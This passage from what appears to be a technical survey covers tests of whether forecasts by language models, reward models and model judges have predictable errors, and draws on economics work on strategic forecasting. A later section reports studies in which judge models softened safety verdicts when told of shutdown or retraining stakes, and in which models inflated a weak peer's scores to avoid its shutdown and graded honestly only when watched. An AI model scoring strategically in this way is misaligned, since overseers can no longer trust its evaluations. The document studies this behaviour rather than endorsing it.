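Gao and colleagues also regressed forecasts on past values when they asked Qwen3-32B to predict monthly returns on large US stocks from 2016 to 2024. The prompts gave the last twelve monthly returns without company names or dates. Holding the other months fixed, a return one percentage point higher in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points, but the actual return in the next month was 0.048 points lower. The slope of the error (actual minus forecast) on the latest return was therefore −0.048 − 0.394 = −0.442. This shows that the errors were related to information in the prompt, and it is clearer evidence of overreaction than the error-revision coefficients.

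Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model for this task on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. Its forecasts then fell by 0.120 points for each extra point of return in the latest month, so the error slope became −0.048 + 0.120 = +0.072. This removed most of the original error in the slope, though the model now predicted a larger reversal than occurred. Fine-tuning also introduced a predictable error in the average forecast, which had been correct but rose to 2.9% a month, when the actual average was 1.1%.

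Different tests can also rank models differently. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of a model trade a stock with each other for 30 rounds and forecast its price. GPT-3.5's forecasts for the current round were too high by 2.41 on average, for a stock worth 14, yet it had the largest share of copies whose successive errors were not significantly correlated. GPT-4o's average error was only 0.04, but most of its copies made errors that correlated with their forecasts. With about 30 forecasts per copy, many copies could have shown no significant correlation because the tests had low statistical power. The copies also set the price they were forecasting, which can hide predictable errors.

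### Changes of belief during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes as the model reasons. Writing b for the starting probability and Δb for the change, they estimated

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

and called β₁ the Martingale Score. Because an efficient forecaster cannot foresee its own revisions, the score should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

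The tests used three kinds of question: future events from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. They covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each with three different sets of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step in writing (chain-of-thought reasoning), the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. The three exceptions were all paper-acceptance questions where the model was instructed to argue only for its existing belief.

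For a single reasoning step, the average chain-of-thought score was 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. If a slope of 0.037 persisted for ten steps, it would widen the spread of beliefs by about 44%. When two copies of a model debated future events instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant.

On future events, settings with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 0.5. This counts against the more favourable explanation that the starting beliefs were too cautious and reasoning corrected them. He et al. did not find the same link for paper decisions. They controlled for the model and the instructions,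 but a correlation across settings can't establish that entrenchment caused the inaccuracy.

The probabilities this study treats as beliefs came from GPT-4o, not from the tested models. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave its own probability after every step. A positive score may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to one-sided arguments.

Random mistakes in these ratings can't explain the positive scores. If a starting rating is too high by chance, the measured change is too low by the same amount, which pushes the slope down, so real entrenchment could be stronger than measured. If true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, independent rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 would lower the slope by about 0.04, enough to cancel the average score for future events.

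A different kind of error has the opposite effect. GPT-4o received the whole list of steps at once, with instructions to rate each step using only that step and those before it. If it failed to disregard the later steps, its early ratings would lean towards the eventual conclusion. If changes of belief have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the starting rating already includes a fifth of each change, the slope would be about +0.04 even with efficient true beliefs. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of other models and two people, at 0.72 to 0.88, but this agreement can't rule out the error if all the judges saw the later steps. A tester could rule it out by showing the judge one step at a time.

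In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read probabilities directly from the models' output instead of using a judge. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with the earlier answers kept in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The only new evidence was the models' own answers, so an efficient forecaster's average probabilities would not have moved.

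Fine-tuning the models to keep their early and late probabilities consistent greatly reduced the drift but didn't reliably improve calibration. With five sample answers in the prompt, Llama's average calibration gap fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on one set of questions but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on another.

Testers who average repeated answers are safer collecting them in separate runs, where earlier answers can't influence later ones. In the same experiment, Llama was right on 78% of a set of common-sense questions when asked directly, but on only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the frequencies in its consecutive answers.

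### When a known alternative scores better

Most tests on real events compare accuracy and don't regress the errors on known signals. Such comparisons can still reveal predictable errors. Let f be the model's forecast and p an alternative that the model could have given. Expanding the squares gives

E[(y − f)(p − f)] = ½(E[(y − f)²] − E[(y − p)²]) + ½E[(p − f)²]

If the alternative has the lower squared error, the right-hand side is positive. The model's errors then tend to have the same sign as p − f, so anyone who knows p and f can predict the errors.

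The simplest alternative to a model's forecasts is to answer 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of a group of language models scored slightly worse, at 0.266, on 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market. This suggests that the forecasts were too extreme, although a difference this small on 208 questions could be chance. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and most did worse than if they had forecast the base rate every time. Doing worse than the base rate is weaker evidence of unused information, because forecasters may not know the base rate of a set of questions in advance.

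A market price in the prompt is a more useful alternative. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that searches the web, and tests it with and without prices on 76 questions from prediction markets:

| Forecast | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

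Without search, the model did worse than the price it had just read. Copying the price would have improved its score, so it failed to make full use of information it certainly had. With search, the model did better than the price. The sample is small, and the events had already happened, so its searches may have returned some later information.

### What recalibration gains imply

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities using its record on earlier questions. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces a forecast f with f′, where

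ln(f′/(1 − f′)) = a + b · ln(f/(1 − f))

and a and b come from resolved questions. If b is above one, the correction moves forecasts away from 0.5. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.78 and 0.9 becomes 0.96. If b is below one, the correction moves forecasts towards 0.5, which is what overconfident models need.

*AIA Forecaster* found that Platt scaling was essential for the best performance and that changing the prompt was largely ineffective. Its system's probabilities needed to be more extreme, unlike those of the overconfident models in Nel's study. With its best search method but without Platt scaling or a step that checks forecasts for consistency, the system scored 0.114 on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. The full system scored 0.108 on the original version of that set. If both figures refer to the same questions, the two steps together improved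 the score by about 0.006.

The only information about the event that the correction uses is the forecast. If the correction improves forecasts on new questions, the model's errors can be predicted from its forecasts, as in a failed Mincer-Zarnowitz test. This doesn't show that the model overlooked a particular piece of evidence. The model may not have had the record of resolved questions needed to make the correction.

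Averaging runs that found different evidence can also produce a forecast that is not extreme enough. Recalibration would then improve the average even though each run made full use of the evidence it found. To test a model for unused information, a tester should recalibrate the separate answers before averaging them.

### What combining forecasts with prices implies

Combining a forecast with a market price is also a form of efficiency regression. If a tester regresses the error on the gap between the price and the forecast,

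y − f = w(p − f) + ε

then the corrected forecast is f + w(p − f) = (1 − w)f + wp, a weighted average of the two. A weight w above zero means that the price contains information that the forecast does not fully reflect. A weight below one means the same about the forecast's contribution to the price.

*AIA Forecaster* reports such a combination for 322 actively traded markets that closed in April and May 2025, with five forecast dates for each. The price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a blend with about a third of its weight on the system beat both. The researchers blocked prediction-market websites when they did not supply the price. The price may therefore have added evidence that the system never saw, so the blend's improvement on the system's score doesn't by itself show that the system ignored anything. The blend's improvement on the price's score shows that traders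 had not fully priced in the information reflected in the system's forecasts. On the smaller set of 76 market questions, blending in the price brought no improvement.

The conclusion is stronger if the model had already seen the market probability. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models forecast whether companies would mention particular words on earnings calls. The prompt gave the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and mixing the resulting forecast with that same probability improved predictions further. If the mixture beats the model's own forecast on new questions, the model gave too little weight to a probability it had been shown, so a missing signal can't explain the error.

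A newer test found that blending language models' forecasts with the market price did not beat the price alone. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and recorded what four search services returned every two days while the questions were open. They later gave the recorded results to four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, but hid the market prices. All four models were less accurate than the market. Their forecasts therefore added no detectable information to the price, but the models could still have used everything they were shown.

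Tao and colleagues also examined the cases where a model trailed the market most. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misread evidence. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Much of the information a model seems to ignore, when compared with the market, may therefore never have appeared in its search results.

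*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared live estimates of economic statistics by four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, with official releases and the consensus of professional forecasters. The consensus for consumer price inflation was within 0.1 percentage points of the release in four of five months, and only GPT-5 matched its accuracy on inflation. All four models were weak at turning points, and Qwen3-235B sometimes got the direction of a change wrong because it relied on outdated figures. It may have ignored newer figures in its prompt, or its search may have missed them. Five releases are too few for an efficiency regression to determine which happened.

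The recorded searches in ForecastGym would allow a more direct test on 2026 models. Each question has two to seven dated sets of evidence, and every model can read the same material. A tester could run the error-revision regression on the models' forecasts, repeat each answer to remove noise, and check whether specific facts in the search results predict the remaining errors.

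## What do predictable errors show about reward models?

A reward model's forecast is the probability p that people prefer answer A to answer B, which is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Let y be 1 if a person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The error is y − p, and the efficiency regression relates it to differences between the answers:

y − p = c + δ₁ΔL + δ₂ΔF + δ₃ΔU + δ₄ΔK + ε

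Each difference is the value for A minus the value for B. L is length, F is the amount of formatting (such as lists and bold text), U is agreement with the user's stated opinion, and K is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward model receives both answers, so it has the information on length, formatting and agreement. It may lack the information needed to identify the correct answer, which can cause errors that depend on correctness. If A is the answer that people saw first, c includes any tendency to favour the first answer, which a model that scores each answer separately can't reproduce.

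Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good but differ by 100 words, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, which implies a 0.7 probability that people choose it. The average error is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 when A is longer and 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 when A is shorter. With length measured in hundreds of words, δ₁ is −0.1, so the model gives length too much weight. Reducing the score difference to 0.41 would give the correct probability, 0.6.

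The regression includes the other variables because they often correlate with length. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, the correct answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, and people choose the correct answer 80% of the time whatever its length. If a reward model always gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being chosen, its average error on the longer answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.06. A regression on length alone would suggest that the model undervalues length. Adding correctness to the regression gives a coefficient of 0.3 on correctness and zero on length.

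### Errors on the training data

A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the list of features in the network's last layer. Training minimizes a logarithmic penalty, and the derivative of that penalty with respect to the weights is −Σ(y − p)(h_A − h_B). If training has no regularization and runs until it converges, this derivative is zero:

Σ(y − p)(h_A − h_B) = 0

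None of these features can then predict the training errors in a linear regression. If some combination of them tracks length, length can't predict the errors either, even if the model handles length badly in other data. A network large enough to memorize every choice has training errors close to zero, so there is little left to predict.

With a regularization penalty of (λ/2)|w|² on the weights, the sum equals λw instead of zero. The model then appears to slightly underweight the features it uses, judging by its training errors.

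A tester therefore needs new pairs of answers, preferably including kinds that were rare in training. The most demanding test uses answers from a model that developers have trained to score highly on the reward model, because that training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. The usual training objective favours high scores but penalizes departures from the original model, with a strength β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the model that best meets this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

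Suppose 1% of the original model's answers have a style that the reward model overrates by 2 points, and the answers otherwise score the same. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that style by e⁴, or about 55, raising its share from 1% to 36%. A regression on the original answers would probably miss an error in 1% of them. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model will help, even if the test uses the true quality of each answer. The same correction can improve training results for one original model and worsen them for another.

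### Raters' mistakes and the model's mistakes

When a reward model overrates an answer, the mistake can come from the raters, from the model or from both. If q is an expert's verdict on which answer is better, then

q − p = (q − y) + (y − p)

The first term is the raters' mistake and the second is the model's. In the example with 100 extra words, suppose experts find the longer answer better in half of the pairs. The reward model's probability of 0.7 is too high by 0.2. The raters account for 0.1 of that, because they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the model adds the other 0.1. If the developer corrects the model to 0.6, it passes the efficiency test because it matches the raters, but its probability is still 0.1 too high.

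*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to flattery. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's position, an ideal reward model with unlimited data will score those answers higher too. More data or a larger model would not correct this, since the reward model is doing what its developers trained it to do.

Written instructions to raters may not prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The researchers scored the answers on a list of qualities and used those scores to fit a reward model to the choices. The coefficient on sycophancy was positive, meaning that a higher sycophancy score raised an answer's reward, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy.

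### Labels from model judges

Developers often replace human raters with language model judges. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines a judge's discrepancy as the probability that the judge prefers an answer minus the probability that a human does. If this discrepancy varies with features of the answers, a reward model trained on the judge's labels can diverge from human preferences.

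Economists who use language models to label text have the same problem. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, consider a researcher who regresses such labels on other variables. The estimated coefficients equal

β = β* + λ

where β* is what the researcher would have found with the correct labels, and λ comes from regressing the labelling mistakes (label minus correct label) on the same variables. High accuracy does not make λ small. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in half of all pairs. One judge disagrees with them in 10% of pairs, always in favour of the longer answer, so it picks the longer one 60% of the time. Another disagrees in 20% of pairs, equally often in each direction, and picks the longer one 50% of the time. The second judge is less accurate but has no bias towards length.

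Testing a reward model against the first judge's labels would be misleading. If the reward model also gives the longer answer a probability of 0.6, those labels would show no predictable error, although people's choices would show one of −0.1.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting correct labels for a small random sample, estimating λ from that sample, and subtracting it. They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, for which trained people had already recorded the policy topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills, labelled them with a language model, and used the human labels for only 250. The uncorrected estimates were often substantially biased, while the corrected ones were reliably close to the truth. Samples of 125 human labels gave similar results. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the human labels alone, so the model's labels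 were still useful.

### How large the biases are

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to running the efficiency regression in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each answer to increase that feature while keeping the rest the same. Three people then compared each pair of answers. The researchers tested four reward models and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

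The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Part of that figure comes from recording only which answer scored higher. If an efficient reward model gives the longer answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred in every pair, it always scores the longer answer higher and conflicts with people in 40% of pairs. The correlations are better evidence of error. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, and rounding a correct probability up to a firm choice would not reverse the sign.

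Some of the bias may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train the reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The people who judged the rewritten answers favoured jargon less, so some of the apparent error may come from testing the models against different raters. The model judges picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

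Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for long answers. Accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6%, when correct answers began with an expression of uncertainty.

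For flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, and then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
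| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The models had the information they needed to reject the wrong suggestions, since they had ranked the right answer first when there was no suggestion. But DeBERTa, the oldest model, also switched away from 40% of its right answers when the user agreed with them, so any added text may disrupt its ranking. These tests also compare the scores with correct answers instead of people's choices, so a reward model that had learned that raters like agreement could fail the tests while predicting the raters well.

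Judges can also favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) regresses judges' scores on human scores for the same answers to estimate how much higher a judge scores its own answers than the human scores would predict. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves strongly, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the estimates, so longer answers don't explain the favouritism. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a Bayesian version of such regressions that estimates several biases and their uncertainty.

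### Correcting the scores

Many corrections regress the reward model's *scores* on length and subtract the fitted part. An efficiency regression uses the model's *errors* instead, which can lead to a different correction. In the example with 100 extra words, the model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.7, and people choose it 60% of the time. Removing all influence of length lowers the probability to 0.5. That is the right correction if the developer wants to match the experts, who find the longer answer better half of the time, but it is 0.1 too low if the developer wants to predict people's choices.

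Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three corrections on a benchmark called RM-Bench. In its easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. These are the accuracies of a reward model called FsfairX:

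| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 71% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82% | 60% | 73% |
| Regression of scores on length | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Changing selected neurons | 89% | 49% | 71% |

The regression turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, and the overall accuracy did not show this reversal. The same method worked well on a second reward model, changing the accuracies from 87% and 46% to 70% and 67%. Changing the neurons most associated with style had little effect on either model's balance.

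Good calibration can also hide predictable errors. The rescaled score differences from the reward model in *WildReward* (2026) match its accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average. But a model that was 70% confident about every pair would be perfectly calibrated if it got 88% of easy pairs right and 52% of an equal number of hard ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained their reward models with added pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated one feature. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models disagreed with the human majority less often on vagueness, jargon and length, but their disagreement rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. They had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the new training made them favour the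 features too little.

Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal states that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy. The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. *From Constitutions to Control* had more success by penalizing the sycophancy coefficient directly. Models trained with the corrected reward responded less to users' stated opinions, including on types of text left out of training.

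A correction that works on test data may still fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that regresses scores on length. With all questions pooled, the method cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models had negative correlations after the correction, three of them larger than before. The correlation within questions matters more because the probability p depends only on the difference between two answers to the same question.

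Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on a reward with a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened its answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already gets lower scores from reward models. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out side effects like this.

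### Scores that change with the consequences

A judge might also misstate its verdict because of the score's consequences. A tester can check for this by adding a sentence about those consequences to a random half of the prompts. The sentence doesn't change the quality of the answers, so if adding it changes the average score, the judge is making a predictable error in at least one of the two conditions. This test doesn't require human labels.

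*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, first with no mention of consequences, then again after being told that low scores would get the judged model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. On two safety datasets, the largest change was on subtly harmful answers, where DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% unsafe with no mention of consequences and 23.3% in the deployment condition. On a third dataset, of general questions, DeepSeek-V3's rate for flawed answers fell from 73.8% to 61.3% in the same condition.

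The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report an average fall of about 3 percentage points across the two safety datasets, but their detailed results average 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard. Some of the changes made the verdicts more accurate. For example, Qwen wrongly called 10% of HarmBench's safe answers unsafe at first, and 7.3% after reading about the consequences.

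A wish to protect the judged model would explain leniency in all three conditions, but not why Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 became stricter about refusals on the third dataset, by up to 11 points. The retraining prompt also described a safety monitoring programme, and the shutdown prompt described a safety audit. The comparison prompt had no neutral text to match the wording added in the three conditions, so the judges may have reacted to the extra wording. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026), a longer and more detailed prompt lowered judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% without mentioning consequences. That prompt made the judges stricter rather than more lenient, but the result shows that wording alone can have a large effect.

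A keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This fits an unintended reaction at least as well as a concealed plan.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives more direct evidence of strategic scoring. It reports that eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI model without being told to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models that were grading a weak peer inflated its scores to keep it above a shutdown threshold, and some graded accurately only when they inferred that people were watching. In these constructed scenarios, the judge had information about what a low score would do to its peer. There is little evidence so far that judges shift scores strategically in ordinary grading, and a reward model given only a question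 and two answers has no information about such consequences.

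## Can the tests tell withholding from ignoring?

A judge that shifts its scores for a purpose can make the same errors as one that handles the evidence badly. Before looking for a purpose, a tester has to address a simpler explanation, that the predictable error may be the best possible report under a penalty other than squared error. For example, if a manager minds needless warnings more than missed delays, a sensible forecaster will keep its delay estimates low.

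### When the best forecast is biased

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, analysed a penalty that depends on the direction of the error:

L(e) = α · e² if the forecast is too low (e > 0)

L(e) = (1 − α) · e² if the forecast is too high (e < 0)

With α = ½ this is ordinary squared-error loss. With α below ½, forecasts that are too high cost more. Let P be the average of the positive errors, counting all other errors as zero, and let N be the average size of the negative errors, counted the same way. The expected penalty is lowest when αP = (1 − α)N. Since the average error is P − N and the average size of the error is P + N, the best forecast satisfies

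E[e | I] = (1 − 2α) · E[|e| | I]

The average error is no longer zero, and it grows as the prediction gets harder. So any signal that predicts the size of the errors also predicts the errors themselves.

For example, suppose that projects with a supplier's warning have a 0.5 chance of being late and the rest have a 0.1 chance. With α = 0.4, a forecast that is too high is penalized 1.5 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The reports that minimize the expected penalty are then 0.4 with a warning and about 0.07 without. The average errors are +0.10 and +0.03, so the efficiency regression has a slope of 0.07 on the warning. The system seems to give the warnings too little weight, although it used them fully.

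Elliott and colleagues derived the bias for any set of signals. If v is the list of signals, including a constant, the estimated coefficients approach

β + (1 − 2α) · (E[vv′])⁻¹ E[v|e|]

where β is the part that reflects real inefficiency. The matrix expression is what a tester would get by regressing the absolute errors on the same signals. In the example, that regression has a slope of 0.345 on the warning, and multiplying by 1 − 2α = 0.2 gives 0.07. Elliott and colleagues recommend reporting this second regression alongside the first, because it shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed penalty.

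The check clears some suspected systems but not others. A system that gives every project a 0.5 chance of being late always misses by exactly 0.5, so its absolute errors don't vary with the warning. In the original example, its average errors are +0.1 with a warning and −0.1 without, and no single value of α makes both optimal.

An asymmetric penalty can also hide inefficiency. Suppose the system wrongly believes that the chances in the new example are 0.6 and 0.14, and lowers its reports because the penalty is larger for forecasts that are too high. With α = 0.4 it reports 0.5 and 0.1. These happen to be the correct chances, so it passes every test. Elliott and colleagues calculated that a real inefficiency as large as 3.5 standard errors can be almost undetectable if the penalty is asymmetric enough.

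### Professional forecasters under a different penalty

Elliott and colleagues then tested forecasts of US output growth by 108 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Ninety of them forecast too little growth on average. Under squared-error loss, the Mincer-Zarnowitz test rejected efficiency at the 5% level for 29 of the 108.

To allow for asymmetry, they estimated α for each forecaster and checked whether one value could explain the errors for several signals at once. If a forecaster ignores a signal, the α that explains the errors linked to that signal will usually differ from the α that explains the average error. The rejection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance if every forecaster were efficient. The asymmetry needed was modest, and most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5.

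Elliott and colleagues warn that their test probably has little power with so few forecasts per person. It rejected nobody with four of the seven sets of signals they tried, although a test at the 5% level should reject about five of 108 efficient forecasters by chance. So the result shows that asymmetric penalties could explain the errors, but it's weak evidence that the forecasters used their information well.

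They also looked for a link with forecasters' jobs, using a smaller survey that records occupation. At the 10% level, the test rejected efficiency with a symmetric penalty for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry economists and six of the 15 bank economists. One might expect that order if commercial pressures matter, but the groups are tiny.

A later objection concerns what α means. In a chapter of *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* written with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023) shows that the method works only if the penalty depends on the error alone. But a central bank might mind a one-point error more when inflation is 9% than when it is 3%. Suppose the change in the penalty from a small change in the forecast is multiplied by a positive function w(f) of the forecast. The forecaster knows f, so the condition for the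 best forecast becomes w(f) times an expression that was already zero. The new penalty may be harsher on high forecasts where the old one was harsher on low ones, but the best forecast stays the same, so we cannot use any record of forecasts and outcomes to distinguish the two penalties.

She and her co-authors tried this on the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of the French budget deficit, using a related family of penalties. The estimated α ranged from 0.46 to 0.33, depending on how strongly the penalty varied with the level, and penalties asymmetric in either direction could explain the forecasts.

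The developer of an AI system at least knows the penalty used in training, but that doesn't establish what the trained system is aiming for. Turtel and colleagues used five scoring rules that all reward the true probability, but the resulting forecasters still differed in how they used the probability scale. The tester can also state the penalty in the question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares a plain request for a medical probability with one that states and explains squared-error scoring. A system that has been told this, believes 0.5 and reports 0.4 can't defend its answer as the one the tester wanted.

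### Looking for a motive in human forecasts

*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents, distinguishes two gaps. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast given all the available evidence and the best forecast given the evidence the agent collected. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the one the agent states. Ignoring and withholding both belong to the reporting gap, so measuring that gap doesn't show which occurred. Economists have tried to go further by working out which errors a particular motive would produce.

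Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, modelled forecasters who want to look skilled before the outcome is known. Clients can judge them only by the pattern of their successive forecasts, so a rational forecaster gives up some accuracy to imitate the pattern typical of skilled forecasters. This should bias forecasts towards those that skilled forecasters make, but in the data the bias was towards those typical of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and found the evidence consistent with ordinary mistakes in judgement.

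That result is evidence against one motive. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes two others, which push forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose an outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus noise that also has variance 1. If the signal is 2, the honest forecast is 1.

| Forecaster's aim | Weight on the signal | Forecast after a signal of 2 | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope |
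|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A reputation among trusting clients | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Winning a contest against many rivals | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Trusting clients who see a forecast of 1 work out that the signal was 2. They later judge the forecaster's talent by how close that signal came to the outcome. The forecaster expects an outcome near 1, so it reports 0.5 to make them believe its signal was 1. Forecasters misreport for a different reason in a contest where only the closest forecast wins. Most rivals forecast near the middle, so a forecaster gains by moving away from the middle because it would share the prize with fewer people if it won.

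Clients may also realize that the forecaster has a reason to shade its numbers. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it then can't convey everything it knows. In their simplest case it can only report "high" or "low", which here means forecasting +0.56 or −0.56. Those forecasts are right on average and have a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of 1, but their average squared error is 0.68, against 0.50 for honest forecasts. So a motive to shade can produce the kind of misreport that is hardest to detect, one that is right on average but uses only part of what the forecaster knows.

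Most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review found exaggeration, as the contest theory predicts, but overconfident forecasters would exaggerate too. Contests also don't always reward exaggeration. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses contests on many yes-or-no events in which the highest total score wins. In one example, a single forecaster knows each event's probability, which is either 0.1 or 0.9, while its rivals know nothing and answer close to 0.5. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win if it reports 0.3 and 0.7 than if it reports close to what it believes. Reporting 0.3 and 0.7 lowers its expected score but makes the score less variable, which protects its lead. A tester would find a slope of 2 and might conclude that the best forecaster in the contest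 is underconfident.

### Public and private information

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, looked for evidence that would be harder to confuse with ordinary overreaction. In their model, a forecaster minimizes its squared error minus λ times its squared distance from the average forecast. If λ is positive, the forecaster benefits from differing from the average. Everyone has seen the public information, so it does this by giving more weight to its private information. Suppose the starting belief, a private signal and a public signal are equally precise. An honest forecaster gives each signal a weight of one third, but a forecaster with λ = 0.5 gives the private signal one half and the public signal one quarter.

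They tested this by adding a public signal to the error-revision regression for individual forecasters:

error = a + β₁ · (revision) + β₂ · (public signal − own previous forecast) + ε

The public signal was the previous survey's average forecast, which everyone can read before answering again. For forecasts three quarters ahead, β₂ was positive for all 15 economic series, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93, and β₁ was negative for 13 of them. So forecasters gave the public signal too little weight, while generally overreacting to the rest of their news. A forecaster that overreacted to all news equally would not show this difference.

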